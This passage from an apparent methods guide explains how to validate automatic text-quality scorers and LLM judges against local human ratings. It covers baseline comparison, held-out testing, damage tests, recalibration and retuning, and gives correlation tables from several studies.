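Some datasets are harder for every scorer, so it helps to subtract a simple metric's correlation from the scorer's, as Zouhar and colleagues did for translation. In figures from Zhong and colleagues, UniEval's summary version beat ROUGE-1 by an average of 0.282 on SummEval (0.474 against 0.192) and 0.132 on data descriptions (0.282 against 0.150), so it seems to have lost more than half its lead.

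However, people rated different qualities in the two tests:

| Test | Quality | ROUGE-1 | UniEval | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummEval | coherence | 0.167 | 0.575 | 0.408 |
| SummEval | consistency | 0.160 | 0.446 | 0.286 |
| SummEval | fluency | 0.115 | 0.449 | 0.334 |
| SummEval | relevance | 0.326 | 0.426 | 0.100 |
| Data descriptions | naturalness | 0.183 | 0.327 | 0.144 |
| Data descriptions | informativeness | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.120 |

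(The figures for data descriptions are averages over restaurants and hotels.)

UniEval's largest margin on SummEval was for coherence, which nobody rated in the data descriptions, so the fairest comparison is between the most similar qualities. The margin fell from 0.334 for fluency in summaries to 0.144 for naturalness in data descriptions, but it rose slightly from 0.100 for relevance to 0.120 for informativeness. UniEval therefore kept its lead on content, which the averages don't show. Even these pairs don't match exactly, since a hotel description, unlike a summary, should usually include everything in the record.

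Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove attenuation either. Noisy ratings multiply both correlations by the same factor, so they shrink the margin too. Dividing one correlation by the other cancels that factor. UniEval's average correlation was 2.5 times ROUGE-1's on SummEval and 1.9 times on data descriptions, a smaller decline than the margins suggest. But ratios become meaningless when the baseline is close to zero.

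### Rating a local sample

The surest way to find out whether a borrowed scorer works is to test it on the texts it will grade. Dai and colleagues advise starting with a summarisation system's role, which means asking who reads its summaries, what those readers want to know and what they might decide afterwards. Those readers can then provide the ratings. How to measure agreement depends on what the scores are for. System-level correlation helps when choosing between two systems, and correlation over single texts helps when choosing the best of several outputs. To catch bad texts, a developer needs to know how often the scorer classifies them correctly.

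About 200 texts from different prompts, with two or three raters each, would give a usable estimate of how well the scorer agrees with people. The texts should come from systems about as similar in quality as the ones the developer wants to compare, because including some very bad systems will make almost any scorer look good. Liu and colleagues sorted pairs of systems by the gap between their human scores, which were based on counting facts. BARTScore had a Kendall correlation of 1.0 on the 11 most different pairs and −0.091 on the 11 most similar.

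If the developer tries several scorers, they should use one part of the sample to choose between them and another to test the winner. Suppose 19 scorers are unrelated to each other and to quality. On a sample of 50 texts, the best of them will still have a correlation with quality of about 0.26 on average, by chance.

Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a realistic example of this kind of search in *AutoMetrics*. For each task, they used some of the human ratings to choose the best of 48 published metrics. They compared that metric with a language model that followed the raters' instructions, and with their own method, AutoMetrics. AutoMetrics has a language model propose criteria for the task, adds suitable published metrics, and fits a weighted combination to the local ratings. The results are Kendall correlations on separate test texts, with Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini as the judging models.

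| Task | Rated texts | Best published metric | Prompted judge (Qwen3) | AutoMetrics (Qwen3) | AutoMetrics (GPT-4o-mini) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified sentences | 360 | 0.246 | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.321 |
| Helpfulness of chat replies | 20,324 | 0.327 | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.324 |
| Product descriptions | 100 | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.334 |
| Code completion | 5,204 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.160 |
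| Travel plans | 72 | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.365 | −0.034 |

Some of the published metrics were designed for the first two tasks. The best of them did about as well as AutoMetrics on chat replies but clearly worse on simplified sentences (0.246 against 0.316 and 0.321 for AutoMetrics). None was designed for the other three tasks, where even the best had correlations below 0.2. The travel-plan result also shows that learning from a small sample can be unreliable, because AutoMetrics had a correlation of 0.365 with one language model and below zero with the other.

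On the three tasks where Ryan and colleagues varied the number of training ratings, results stopped improving after about 80. That many ratings is enough to fit a combination of metrics like theirs. Testing the combination requires separate texts, and the confidence intervals above show that 80 is rather few for that.

### Comparisons and deliberate damage

Comparing the scorer with its untuned base model on the local sample shows whether the summary training helps on this task. Comparing it with a surface metric, such as length or word overlap, shows whether it does more than follow an obvious shortcut. A prompted language model is also worth including, since it may be the most practical alternative.

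If people rated several qualities, the developer should correlate every score with every rating, as in the tables of UniEval's single-quality models. When ratings of different qualities are correlated with each other, a method by Ernst and colleagues can help. It groups texts that people rated about equally on one quality, such as relevance, then calculates the scorer's correlation with ratings of another, such as coherence, within each group. Broad differences in relevance then can't explain why the scores agree with the coherence ratings.

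Damage tests don't need new ratings, so Dai and colleagues place them first in their own procedure. Ryan and colleagues use two measures. Sensitivity is the share of damaged texts that score lower than the originals. Stability is based on harmless edits, such as rephrasing:

stability = 1 − average |score of the original − score of the edited text|,

with scores scaled to run from 0 to 1. If a scorer lowers its score for 43 of 50 damaged texts, its sensitivity is 0.86. If harmless edits move its scores by 0.05 on average, its stability is 0.95. Neither measure is enough alone. A scorer that gave every text the same score would be perfectly stable but have a sensitivity of zero. Sensitivity also counts a tiny drop the same as a large one, so the size of the drops should be checked too.

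AutoMetrics had a sensitivity of 81% to 98% on the three tasks tested. But a language model came up with the errors used in the test, so a developer should add errors that matter for their own task. For hotel descriptions, these could include deleting the price or reversing "allows dogs". The developer should also make the same kinds of change in news summaries. If the scorer detects a wrong number in a summary but not in a hotel description, the problem is the new conditions. If it misses both, the developer should trust it less on summaries as well.

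### Use, recalibrate, retune or reject

A developer can use the scorer unchanged if it clearly beats the surface metric, matches ratings of the quality being measured, detects the important errors and does at least as well as the simpler alternatives. This applies only to the purpose tested, such as ranking systems.

Recalibration is for a scorer that ranks texts well but grades too generously or too strictly. Isotonic calibration, one common method, converts each score into a typical human rating without reversing the order of any two scores. It can correct grades that are too high or low overall, or help set a cut-off, but it can't fix a poor ranking. It may even make the ranking worse by giving different scores the same value. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, calibrated ten LLM judges with this method. On one set of ratings of summary completeness, Gemini 2.5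 Flash's Kendall correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.54 because many of its 5s became 4s.

Retuning on local ratings makes sense if the scorer ranks texts poorly but its errors look like ones it could learn to correct, as they did when medical ratings improved COMET. A random split of the data is too easy a test if the retuned scorer will have to handle new kinds of text. It is better to train on all but one dataset, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset.

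Li and colleagues did this with a system called Jury-on-Demand. It leaves the ten judges unchanged but trains small models to predict, for each text, which judges are likely to agree with people. It then averages the grades of the most promising ones, giving more weight to those it expects to be reliable. When every dataset was represented in training, the system had the highest average correlation on all six combinations of task and quality. These are the Kendall correlations on datasets it hadn't trained on:

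| Dataset left out | What people rated | Jury-on-Demand | Fixed jury | Best single judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALCE | relevance of answers | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | relevance of answers | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| MS MARCO | relevance of answers | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| DialSummEval | groundedness of summaries | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| SummEval | groundedness of summaries | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
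| TL;DR | groundedness of summaries | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| UniSumEval | groundedness of summaries | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Jury-on-Demand beat the fixed jury on six of the seven datasets, but on SummEval its training made it worse. The trained selection helped on MS MARCO even though the correlation there (0.46) was much lower than on SummEval (0.63), so the raw correlations alone would have been misleading about where the training failed. An average over all seven datasets would have hidden the failure on SummEval.

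A developer should reject the scorer if it does no better than length or word overlap on a sample large enough to show a difference, or if it misses the errors that matter and retuning doesn't help. Another warning sign is isotonic calibration giving every text in a dataset the same score, which happens when higher grades from the judge don't go with higher ratings from people. Li and colleagues found this for several of the weaker judges they tested.
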